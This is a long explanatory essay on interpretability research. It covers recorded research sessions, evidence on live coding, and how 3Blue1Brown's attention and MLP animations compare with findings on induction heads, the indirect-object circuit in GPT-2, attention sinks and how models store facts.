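Some of what a researcher knows may be impossible to write down. After studying scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, the sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1974 that some skills can be passed on only through contact with people who already have them. A recorded session offers part of that contact by letting viewers watch a researcher work, but the researcher can't watch them try the same thing and point out their mistakes. Baker got some of this feedback through the comments, but only because he could describe his own mistake.

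He said that the video had taught him a lot, but people are poor judges of how much they have learned from watching. Nobody seems to have tested whether recorded research sessions make viewers better researchers. The closest controlled evidence comes from programming courses, where some instructors do "live coding", writing a program in front of the class and explaining their thinking as they go. Educational theorists call this modelling, and it is supposed to teach habits that a finished program doesn't reveal, such as building in small steps and tracking down errors.

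Shah, Hogan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Live Coding in CS1*, compared two lecture groups in an introductory course at the University of California, San Diego. The same instructor taught both groups the same material. At 9:30 the instructor showed finished code on slides and annotated it, and at 11:00 wrote the code live, sometimes making an error on purpose to show how to fix it. Students chose their group without knowing about the difference. The study covers 115 students who saw finished code and 110 who saw live coding. About half of each group had programmed before, and the two groups' average grades on entering the course were almost the same.

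The researchers wanted to measure how students work as well as whether they get the right answer. They set nine timed programming tasks, most of them ten minutes long, and saved a copy of each student's code every time the student ran it. From these copies they could tell how gradually students built up a program and how often they repeated an error. They also counted the print statements students added to see what their code was doing, a technique the instructor had used in the live lectures.

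They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in how students built and debugged programs or in how productive they were. Assignment and exam scores were no different either. Students in the live group were more likely to report having seen step-by-step development, debugging and testing in the lectures, but they didn't do more of it themselves. More of them also complained that the lectures were too fast and made it hard to take notes. The newsletter post *is live coding worth it* points out that the only statistically significant results in the paper concern possible drawbacks.

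Other comparisons are only slightly more encouraging. Shah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rubin, in which the two groups did about equally well on exams and assignments, but the live-coding group got significantly higher marks on a large programming project. In another, with 180 students on an advanced course in India, live coding reduced the mental effort students wasted on following the lecture, but test results showed no significant difference in learning. *Live coding prompts engagement, but not necessarily grades* (2025) draws the conclusion in its title from a course that one instructor taught in two consecutive quarters, once with live coding and once without.

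| Study | Who took part | Effect of live coding on learning | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | Introductory class | Higher marks on a large project, similar exam results | None described |
| Soosai Raj and colleagues | 180 students, advanced course in India | No significant difference | Less wasted mental effort |
| Shah and colleagues, 2023 | 225 students, introductory course | No significant difference in working habits or marks | More complaints about pace and note-taking |
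| *Live coding prompts engagement, but not necessarily grades* | Introductory course, two quarters | Not necessarily better grades | More engagement |

It is hard to say how far this applies to Nanda's viewers. Most of these students were beginners, while many people who watch a 90-minute video of someone training a transformer can already program. The students couldn't pause a live lecture, but viewers can pause a recording, so the complaint about speed doesn't apply. All the students were also writing programs every week, and that practice may have taught both groups the same habits regardless of the lectures. Viewers who have never seen anyone do interpretability research might gain more from watching it. Rubin's result is also consistent with live coding helping most with large projects, which are more like research than a ten-minute task is. But the 2023 study directly tested whether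 watching someone work changes how people work, and its result should lower expectations for these videos.

The problem may be that the audience has nothing to do. Shah, Rexin and colleagues raise this concern about ordinary live coding, in which students "simply observe" the instructor, and compare it with a version that adds exercises and discussion between students. Some viewers of Nanda's recording did something similar without being asked. Logan Riggs reported that five people had watched it together, pausing the video to predict what would come next, and that they had a lot of fun and wanted a second part. Pausing to predict makes viewers commit to an expectation, which is the habit that Baker found he was missing. It only works with a recording of research in progress, because the answer has to come later in the video.

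### What the viewer doesn't see

Nanda picked a tidy question and would have held back a result that was too messy, so his viewers can see mistakes within a project that worked but are unlikely to see a project that failed. Anyone who used the published sessions to estimate how often research succeeds would be too optimistic, as they would be if they relied on journal papers.

Much of what he recorded was also unavailable, at least at first. In 2023 he told The Inside View that he had seven hours of research sessions on his channel and another 16 that he "should really get around to putting out sometime", so about 30 per cent of the total was public. He seems to have been slow to release the rest rather than secretive, but viewers couldn't tell whether the unreleased hours were typical. He made the recordings by announcing that he would do research on a video call for several hours and inviting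 people to watch, which he found a great way to get work done. Having an audience probably makes a researcher talk more and stay more focused than they would alone.

His later sessions are longer. The "mover heads" in the title of the five-hour one are probably heads like those in the GPT-2 circuit that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. In another two-part session, also listed by clip.africa, he spends two and a half hours studying how a one-layer toy language model balances parentheses, which means keeping track of how many are still open. These recordings give a better idea of how long research takes than the first one does. But even five hours is short compared with the months a paper can take, and a single session can't show a researcher gradually losing confidence in an idea.

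In the first session, Nanda used Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Baker's one criticism was that Nanda explained the code he wrote himself but tended to move on when Copilot filled in the details. He asked Nanda to explain what the tool had done and why it was what he wanted. Nanda promised to keep this in mind and wondered whether he should turn Copilot off.

AI coding agents make this problem worse, because they can write and run a whole experiment from a short request. If a researcher filmed the positional session with an agent today, viewers might see the request, a wait and a graph. The agent might use the wrong function for the warm-up and correct it without anyone noticing, or leave the mistake in code that neither the researcher nor the audience reads. Viewers could still learn how the researcher words a request and decides whether to trust the result,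 if the researcher does both aloud. They could also check the code for mistakes afterwards, as MadHatter did, but they would miss the 15 minutes of someone trying to work out what went wrong.

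## How attention is animated, and what attention heads have been found to do

Every attention head does the same arithmetic, so an animator can show how attention works without knowing what any trained head does. In 3Blue1Brown's Chapter 6, released in April 2024, Sanderson and Sun show an imaginary head processing the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". Researchers have described many heads in trained models, and most of the well-known ones do something quite different.

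### One head, one sentence

The look-up table gives "tower" the same embedding in every text, presumably one close to other large, tall things. If the text says "Eiffel tower", the model should move the vector towards Paris and iron, and if it says "miniature Eiffel tower", the model should also move it away from large things. An attention head computes changes of this kind. In the main example, the head uses adjectives to update the vectors of nouns, so the vector for "creature" comes to represent a fluffy blue creature.

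The head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, W_Q, to get a query of 128 numbers. Sanderson and Sun picture the query for "creature" as a question about whether any adjectives stand in front of it. Multiplying by another matrix, W_K, gives each position a key of the same length, which they picture as a possible answer. The head compares a query with a key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The film draws the dot products as a grid of dots, with large dots where the keys for "fluffy" and "blue" meet the query for "creature".

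Next, the head divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length, here √128 or about 11.3. Sanderson and Sun mention numerical stability as the reason. Long vectors tend to have large dot products, and without the division the head would often put nearly all its weight on one token. To apply the causal mask, the program sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights between 0 and 1:

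weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

If the scores for "creature" over the first four words are 0, 3, 3 and 0, their exponentials add up to about 42.2, and the weights are about 0.02, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.02.

| Token | Dot product | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| fluffy | 33.9 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.48 |
| blue | 33.9 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.48 |
| creature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
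| each later word | any | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

The head also computes a value vector v for each token, and uses the weights to mix them:

change to "creature" = 0.02 v(A) + 0.48 v(fluffy) + 0.48 v(blue) + 0.02 v(creature)

The model adds this change to the residual stream at "creature", along with the changes from the other 95 heads in the block. The formula for all positions at once is V softmax(KᵀQ/√d), where the columns of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of a key.

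Even in an imaginary adjective head, the queries and keys must reflect where words are as well as which ones are adjectives. Three adjectives come before "forest". If each had a score of 3 and the other five words had 0, each adjective would get a weight of 0.31, and "fluffy" and "blue" would modify "forest" as much as "verdant" does.

### The value matrix in two parts

A value vector has to be as long as the vector it changes, which in GPT-3 means 12,288 numbers. Producing it with one square matrix would take about 151 million parameters per head. Across all of GPT-3's heads, that comes to 1.4 trillion parameters, eight times the size of the actual model.

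GPT-3 uses two narrow matrices instead. One reduces the vector to 128 numbers and the other expands it back to 12,288. Sanderson and Sun call them "value down" and "value up", noting that these are not the conventional names. Each has 12,288 × 128 = 1,572,864 parameters, as do W_Q and W_K, so a head has about 6.3 million. With 96 heads in each of 96 layers, the total is just under 58 billion.

In the usual textbook notation, "value matrix" means only the part that reduces the vector. The parts that expand it again belong to the output matrix that all the heads in a block share. Anthropic's framework paper cuts that matrix into one piece per head, W_O, and multiplies each piece by that head's value matrix, W_V. The product W_O W_V is the same map as the film's "value down" followed by "value up". Researchers call it the output-value circuit, or OV circuit.

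If x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors in the residual stream, the head's output at position i is

Aᵢ₁ W_O W_V x₁ + Aᵢ₂ W_O W_V x₂ + … + Aᵢᵢ W_O W_V xᵢ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The textbook procedure mixes the short vectors and expands the result, while the film expands each vector and then mixes them. The answer is the same because both steps are linear.

The film's version makes it easier to separate where a head copies from and what it copies. The weights A, which depend only on queries and keys (the query-key or QK circuit), determine the source. The map W_O W_V determines the content, and researchers can study it without running the model on a sentence. This presentation is closer to research practice than most textbook notation, although programmers have good reason to keep the shared matrix, which runs faster.

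### Where the film and the papers use different conventions

Viewers who go on to read research papers will find the direction of attention described in reverse. Sanderson and Sun say that "fluffy" attends to "creature", which matches the flow of information. In Anthropic's paper, as in most, the present token attends to a previous one, so "creature" attends to "fluffy". The grids can also differ. The film gives each query a column and applies softmax down it, while *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives each query a row. The numbers are the same, but someone who reads the paper's grid as if it were laid out like the film's would confuse the word that receives information with the word that supplies it.

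Sanderson and Sun also say that the embedding contains the word's position. This is correct for GPT-2, but many current models instead apply position to the queries and keys when a head compares them. The general attention formula in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes each score from a query, a key and the positions of the two tokens. In such a model, the head at "forest" could favour the nearest adjective without any position information in the embedding.

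The film calls the vector at each position an "embedding" throughout the network, which suggests that it always stands for a word whose meaning is getting richer. Anthropic's researchers prefer "residual stream", partly because they think the vector often reserves space for information about other tokens. Several of the attention heads they and others have found depend on that information.

### From the adjective head to induction heads

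Sanderson and Sun warn that the adjective head is made up. They also ask what its query matrix would do to words that aren't nouns, and answer, "Who knows." These caveats are clear enough, but viewers may remember the example of the fluffy creature better.

The closest real examples to the heads the film imagines are in BERT, an older transformer that reads in both directions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Clark and colleagues found heads that attend to the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns (words like "the") and the objects of prepositions. These heads picked out the right word more than 75 per cent of the time, so heads can follow grammatical relations. But the accuracy figures only measure where the heads attend. They don't show that a noun's vector takes on the meaning of the word it attends to, which depends on the OV circuit.

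Other heads record something about a word's neighbours without changing the word's meaning. One is the previous-token head, the first head in the induction circuit. In the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), this head records at "sat" that the previous word was "cat". That record doesn't help the model understand "sat", but it lets the induction head find that position when "cat" appears again.

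Suppose that at the second "cat", the induction head's score for "sat" is 5 and its scores for the other eight tokens are 0. Then "sat" gets a weight of 148.4/156.4, or about 0.95. The head's OV circuit then raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. Once the program has appended "sat", the same two steps produce "on", and then the rest of the phrase.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Such a head must attend to the token that came next the previous time and make the model more likely to output it. Researchers still use a version of this test. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with 50 random tokens and an exact copy. A head's score is the average attention weight it gives, from each token in the copy, to the token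 that followed the same token in the original. Heads that score above 0.3 always count as induction heads, and heads below 0.1 never do. Between those limits, the cut-off depends on where the ranked scores level off. The score tests only the attention requirement of the 2022 definition, not the effect on output, and the label can cover heads of very different strengths.

More recent work also makes the mechanism look less like pure copying. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) analyses an artificial setting in which the next token depends only on the last few tokens. When its attention scores are very large, the induction circuit just counts what followed earlier matches. When they are smaller, it also gives some weight to tokens that don't match, like the remaining 0.05 in the "cat" example. The result resembles smoothing, which older language models used to avoid ruling out continuations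 absent from their training data. The apparent imprecision may therefore improve the predictions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models with MLP blocks but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

### What induction heads contribute

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning means using the text in the prompt to get better at a task, without any change to the weights. They studied 34 transformers and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. Their evidence was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and they presented it as preliminary.

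In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Adding this output to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten worked examples of a task followed by a new case, and disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

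Disabling induction heads at first seemed to reduce accuracy substantially. But some heads score highly as both induction heads and function-vector heads, so the researchers repeated the test while leaving the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads active. The models then lost little accuracy, and in those with more than a billion parameters, the loss was about the same as from disabling heads at random. When the researchers disabled function-vector heads and left the top induction heads active, accuracy still fell sharply.

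Part of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from how each team measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th to see how much the extra context helps. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. So induction heads help a model use a long text, but they seem to contribute little directly when a large model learns a task from a few examples.

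Induction heads may still matter during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and they never saw the reverse. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that strengthening induction heads also improved in-context learning, and treats this as causal support for the 2022 hypothesis. Very repetitive training data, much of it LaTeX and XML code, made the heads form sooner. The improvement in in-context learning seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result, but if induction heads develop into function-vector heads, strengthening them early could help even if the finished model mostly relies on function-vector heads. The studies may also be measuring different things under the same name.

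### Twenty-six heads that find a name

The film shows one head working alone, but heads in trained models often depend on each other. The best-known example is the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which Nanda discussed on video with three of its authors. The paper sorts the heads into seven kinds. The table shows what each kind does in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

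| Kind of head | Active at | Attends mostly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Records where the first "John" is |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Supplies the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition | "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
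| Name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Makes "Mary" more likely |
| Negative name mover | "to" | "Mary" | Makes "Mary" less likely |
| Backup name mover | "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers fail |

The name movers work by the same arithmetic as the film's head. On average, they give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention weight. They attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because S-inhibition heads in earlier layers have changed the vector at "to", and therefore the name movers' queries. These earlier heads pass on which name to avoid and where it appears, and Wang and colleagues found that the position matters more. Much of the circuit therefore handles pointers to places in the text, which the film's picture of words absorbing meaning leaves out.

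To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers took the vector at a name after the first MLP block, applied a head's OV circuit (W_O W_V) to it and converted the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. This test needs the film's combined value map because the textbook value matrix alone produces a vector too short to convert into token scores.

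The induction heads in this circuit use the ordinary matching mechanism, but instead of predicting the next word, they give later heads the information that "John" has appeared before and where. A head that passes the test on random tokens may therefore have a different function in a real sentence. Wang and colleagues say they did not work out how the heads in this circuit perform theirs.

They also measured how much of the behaviour the circuit explains. The full model scores "Mary" 3.56 higher than "John" on average, before softmax. The circuit keeps 87 per cent of this difference when all the other heads are replaced by their average output. But when the researchers disabled all the name movers in the full model, the difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.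 In the worst case, the two results were 3.09 apart, which is also 87 per cent of the original difference. The circuit can mostly do the task alone, but it doesn't include everything the model uses. Barez and colleagues describe this as a common problem, because models often have several redundant ways to produce a behaviour.

Knowing the circuit helped the researchers find sentences that cause the model to make mistakes. The circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they repeated Mary's too, for example by mentioning that she had a good day before John hands over the milk. The model then wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

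The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small gets 79.7 per cent of such sentences right, which seems to conflict with the 99.3 per cent from 2022. The older figure is the share of sentences where the model ranks "Mary" above "John". If the newer one requires "Mary" to rank above every other token, that would explain at least part of the gap.

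### Heads that attend to the first token

Softmax weights always add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. This is a problem at "roamed", because the film's adjective head has nothing useful to add to a verb. If the five available words all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.2, and the head adds the average of their value vectors to "roamed". If "A" instead has a score of 5 and the other four words have 0, "A" gets a weight of 0.97, and the head adds almost nothing as long as the value vector for "A" is small.

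Researchers call a token that attracts a lot of attention for no apparent reason an attention sink. It is usually the first token in the text. Barbero and colleagues counted the heads in Meta's trained Llama 3.1 models that give the first token at least 0.8 of their attention weight on average. They found that 46 per cent of heads did so in the model with 8 billion parameters, and 78 per cent in the model with 405 billion.

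One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B shows how this works. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start of the text. Among the value vectors that Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the start marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and hardly any otherwise.

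*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that an ordinary first token, not only a special marker, can be the sink. Its key and value vectors are shorter than those of other tokens, but its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce high attention scores.

In GPT-2, attention concentrates on the first token because of its position. Ran-Milo and colleagues cut 300 passages of English, mathematics and code to 40 tokens each and examined eight of the model's twelve layers. On average, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 0.563 of their attention weight. Erasing the first token's embedding left this almost unchanged, at 0.561, but replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced it to 0.017.

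They traced the effect partly to a detail that the film leaves out. To get a query, GPT-2 multiplies a vector by W_Q and then adds a fixed list of numbers, called a bias, which is the same at every position. The bias matches the key at the first position especially well, so that position starts with a high score whichever word the query comes from. When the researchers removed the bias, the average weight fell to 0.251. A realistic animation of GPT-2 processing the sentence about the fluffy creature would probably show much of the weight going to "A".

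Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to keep information from mixing too much across many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start marker. In small models they trained themselves, longer training texts also led to stronger sinks.

Removing the marker is a harsh test, however, for a model that has always had one. In another of their experiments, removing it from a small model that had always seen it in first place almost eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker formed a weaker sink on whatever token came first, and its loss was 2.70, almost the same as the first model's with the marker. Ran-Milo and colleagues also point out that models without GPT-2's query bias or position vectors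 still form sinks, presumably by other means, and that a few architectures reportedly have little or no sink. This suggests sinks are a common way for a head to do nothing, but probably not the only one.

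## How stored facts are animated, and what researchers found when they looked

The sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" doesn't mention basketball, so a model that completes it correctly must get the answer from its weights. 3Blue1Brown's Chapter 7, on MLP blocks, uses this sentence to show how a single neuron could store the fact. The example comes from a study in which researchers looked for such facts in a trained model but could not work out how its neurons store them.

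### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Sanderson and Sun begin by assuming that the model's vector space has a direction M for the first name Michael, a direction J for the surname Jordan and a third direction for basketball, all nearly perpendicular. The dot product of a vector E with M is 1 if E encodes the first name Michael, and zero or negative otherwise. They also assume that an earlier attention block has copied "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Otherwise, the MLP block at "Jordan" would receive only the surname.

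The block multiplies E by a matrix, which means taking the dot product of E with each row. Suppose one row is M + J. The result is M·E + J·E, which is 2 for Michael Jordan and at most 1 for anyone else. Next, the block adds a fixed number called a bias, here −1. The nonlinear function, ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The neuron's value is therefore

ReLU(M·E + J·E − 1)

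| Name | M·E | J·E | Sum minus 1 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is an AND gate because it is active only when both names are present. The second matrix has one column for each neuron. The block multiplies each column by its neuron's value and adds the results to the residual stream. If this neuron's column is the basketball direction, the vector at "Jordan" gains that direction after "Michael" but not after "Alexis". Without ReLU, the neuron's value for Serena Williams would be −1, and the block would subtract the basketball direction from her vector. Many models use a smoother function, GELU, which would give about 0.84 for Michael Jordan and −0.16 for Serena Williams, so the block would still subtract a little of the basketball direction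 from her vector.

A column can also be the sum of several directions. Sanderson and Sun suggest that this one might include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 as well.

They then count the parameters to show where the 116 billion in GPT-3's MLP blocks come from. Each of the 96 blocks has 49,152 neurons and takes in vectors of 12,288 numbers, so each of its two matrices has about 604 million parameters.

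They mention near the beginning that nobody has a full explanation of how models store facts, but they don't ask whether real models store them as in the example until after this count. They then answer that individual neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan", probably because of superposition. A viewer who stops at "That's all there is to an MLP" will have seen a complete mechanism without being warned that single neurons rarely work this way.

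### Fifteen hundred athletes

The study behind the example is *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2023, with Nanda as research lead. The team used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model they found that could name the sports of many athletes. Each prompt gave one example from golf, then named another athlete and left the sport for the model to fill in.

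The researchers kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Picking one of the three sports at random would give the right answer about a third of the time. They set the threshold to exclude most of these lucky guesses, though some could still get in.

They disabled parts of the network, measured the effect on accuracy, and found that the model completes the prompt in three steps. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP blocks then change the vector at that position until a simple classifier can read the sport from it. In much later layers, attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 is especially important to this last step. When the team replaced the rest of the computation with a classifier built from that head's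 weights, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent.

Most of the lookup takes place in five MLP blocks, 2 to 6, counting from 0. It hardly depends on the rest of the prompt. When the team gave the model only the athlete's name and disabled all the attention heads from layer 2 onwards, it still got up to 94 per cent of the sports right, or 85 per cent if they stopped after block 6. Pythia apparently looks up an athlete's sport whenever it processes the name, even if the text has nothing to do with sport.

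For two-token names, the team could also simplify the first step by replacing it with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, with only a small loss of accuracy. This sum is very close to the film's starting point, a vector that contains both M and J.

### What the neurons were not doing

Google DeepMind's researchers still had to explain how five MLP blocks map an athlete's first and last names to a sport. In the third post, they describe nearly the same neuron as the film, ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), and call it the simplest way to compute an AND. But they expected a model to store facts more compactly than one neuron per athlete, so they tested a version in which athletes share neurons.

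Suppose one neuron is used for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It responds to either first name followed by either surname, so "Tim Jordan" also activates it. This does little harm if each athlete has several neurons and shares each one with a different set of people. If Michael Jordan has ten neurons, all ten add basketball to his vector, while "Tim Jordan" may activate only one of them.

If this were right, the five blocks could work in parallel, because every neuron would map the names directly to the facts. The team tested this by cutting the connections between pairs of blocks. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from block 2, so later blocks seem to rely on something earlier blocks compute.

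The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. They took nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, replaced the value of each neuron in the five blocks with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was little help in predicting its effect on another. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year of his NBA draft, 1984, and the year of an Olympic appearance, 1992, perhaps because both answers are years. This result is also evidence against the film's example of a single neuron that supplies basketball, the Bulls and the number 23 together.

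Finally, the neurons that pass the sport on to the head in layer 16 should compute the AND themselves. To check this, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than one would expect from its responses to each part:

excess = (both names) − (Michael only) − (Jordan only) + (neither)

For the film's neuron, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0 before ReLU and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 after it, so the whole AND arises in that neuron. In Pythia, only about 23 per cent of the excess that reached the head arose this way for the median athlete. Earlier neurons must have computed most of the rest. The researchers were wary of relying too much on this measurement because they had made many subjective choices in setting it up.

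### Scrambled names and a baseball neuron

The team's other hypothesis was that early blocks scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any similar name, and later blocks look up the scrambled version. Scrambling would solve a problem with adding names together. If a neuron's input is one number for the first name plus another for the surname, then

input(Michael Jordan) + input(Tim Duncan) = input(Michael Duncan) + input(Tim Jordan)

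If the inputs for both real players exceed the level that activates the neuron, the input for at least one of the made-up names must exceed it too. Scrambled names are no longer sums, so the neuron can respond only to the real players.

Google DeepMind's researchers found mixed evidence. Most blocks went 60 to 70 per cent of the way towards destroying the additive structure of the names. But if the blocks had only scrambled the names before lookup began, a classifier could not have read the athlete's sport until then. Instead, its accuracy rose slightly after each block, with a larger improvement between blocks 4 and 5. Early blocks also produced larger outputs for real athletes' names than for invented combinations, so their processing already differed for familiar names. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis. They thought a looser version, in which scrambling and lookup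 overlap, might be partly true, but found no good way to disprove it.

One neuron in block 5 had a fairly clear role. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It wasn't specific to baseball, since it also responded to "External" in "External Links", but it is still the most readable neuron the team describes. Unlike the film's neuron, which responds to one man and adds several facts about him, it responds to many players and promotes one fact.

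The researchers never explained how the weights of the five blocks carry out the lookup. After the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, they said they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal". They suspected there might be little to find. No rule connects Tim Duncan's name with basketball, so a model has to memorise each athlete's sport separately, and nothing in training favours doing this in a way that people can follow. But 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in those blocks, so a larger set might have revealed more.

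Sanderson and Sun accurately report the study's general conclusion that the facts seem to be in the MLP blocks. However, the study did not establish the mechanism they animate, and its findings partly contradict that mechanism.

### Storing facts without a neuron for each

Interpretability researchers have a general argument against the idea that a model uses one neuron for each person. The vector for "Michael" can't hold everything a model has learned about every Michael, because it seems to hold only about 30 to 100 active features at once. The model therefore has to retrieve facts when they are relevant, using AND gates that combine "Michael" with "Jordan" and "sport". If it can recall more facts than it has neurons, it must compute more AND gates than it has neurons. In Pythia, though, the lookup worked almost as well from the name alone, so the word "sport" probably matters mostly later,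 when attention heads copy out the answer.

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, a November 2025 paper by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford, shows how to build an MLP block that stores facts efficiently. The block compresses each name into a short code and then expands the code into the answer. The number of parameters it needs for F facts grows in proportion to F log F, the slowest growth theoretically possible. Earlier experiments suggest that trained language models store facts at about the same rate.

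To use the block in a one-layer transformer, the researchers had to change the network around it. Among other changes, they removed the residual connections, through which each block adds to the residual stream. The transformer then recalled more than 99 per cent of the facts in an artificial task. In a related experiment, they swapped one trained block for another that held different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers without further training.

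Eight months later, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, published a simpler recipe that tolerates some noise in what attention supplies. Let k₁ to k_F be the vectors for the names and v₁ to v_F the vectors for the corresponding facts. The first half of the block multiplies its input x by two random matrices, A and G, and then multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry:

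φ(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Gx)

The second half is a single matrix B, which needs no training because a formula gives it directly:

B = (1/F) × (v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_Fφ(k_F)ᵀ)

For an input q, the block's output is then

Bφ(q) = (1/F) × [(φ(k₁)·φ(q)) v₁ + … + (φ(k_F)·φ(q)) v_F]

The output is a weighted mix of all the stored facts, and each fact's weight depends on how similar its name is to the input. On average, this similarity is proportional to the square of the dot product. In the film's notation, let Michael Jordan be M + J and Michael Phelps be M + P, where M, J and P are perpendicular unit vectors. The dot product of M + J with itself is 2, and with M + P it is 1, so the squares are 4 and 1. When the input is Michael Jordan, basketball therefore gets about four times the weight of swimming. Storing more people called Michael would add more interference, and a larger block would reduce the random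 variation around these averages.

Like the film's block, this one has a matrix, a nonlinear step and another matrix, and it can store the same fact. But the rows of A and G are random, so no neuron is reserved for Michael Jordan, and every neuron contributes to every fact. In the simplest setting that Garcia and colleagues tested, trained blocks needed only a sixth to a tenth as many parameters as this construction, so training must find a more efficient way to store facts. The researchers say it is an open question how pretrained language models store them.

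### Neurons tied to one name

Some of the evidence from 2026 fits the film better. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single person, place or other entity. For each of 200 popular entities, they gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six layers.

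In one test of whether the model uses such neurons, the researchers multiplied the value of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 and measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is the model's performance with an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.12, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and the neuron for Paris was the same in several languages.

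The researchers also tried to supply an entity's identity without its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity's vector, and then activated the chosen neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. They tested only the 109 questions the model could answer with the name present, and they chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they admit may inflate the result.

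Yona and colleagues did not include Michael Jordan among their 200 entities or Pythia among their seven models. The evidence that single neurons matter was stronger in one of those models than in the other six. Some neurons also served two related names, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. The two studies' results may differ because the models do, or Pythia may have similar neurons that the earlier team's test on one athlete missed.

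Even in Qwen, the neurons may not hold the facts. Yona and colleagues think each one helps the model identify who or what the text is about, and that many neurons in later parts of the network then supply the details. In the film, a neuron in one block both identifies the subject and supplies the details.

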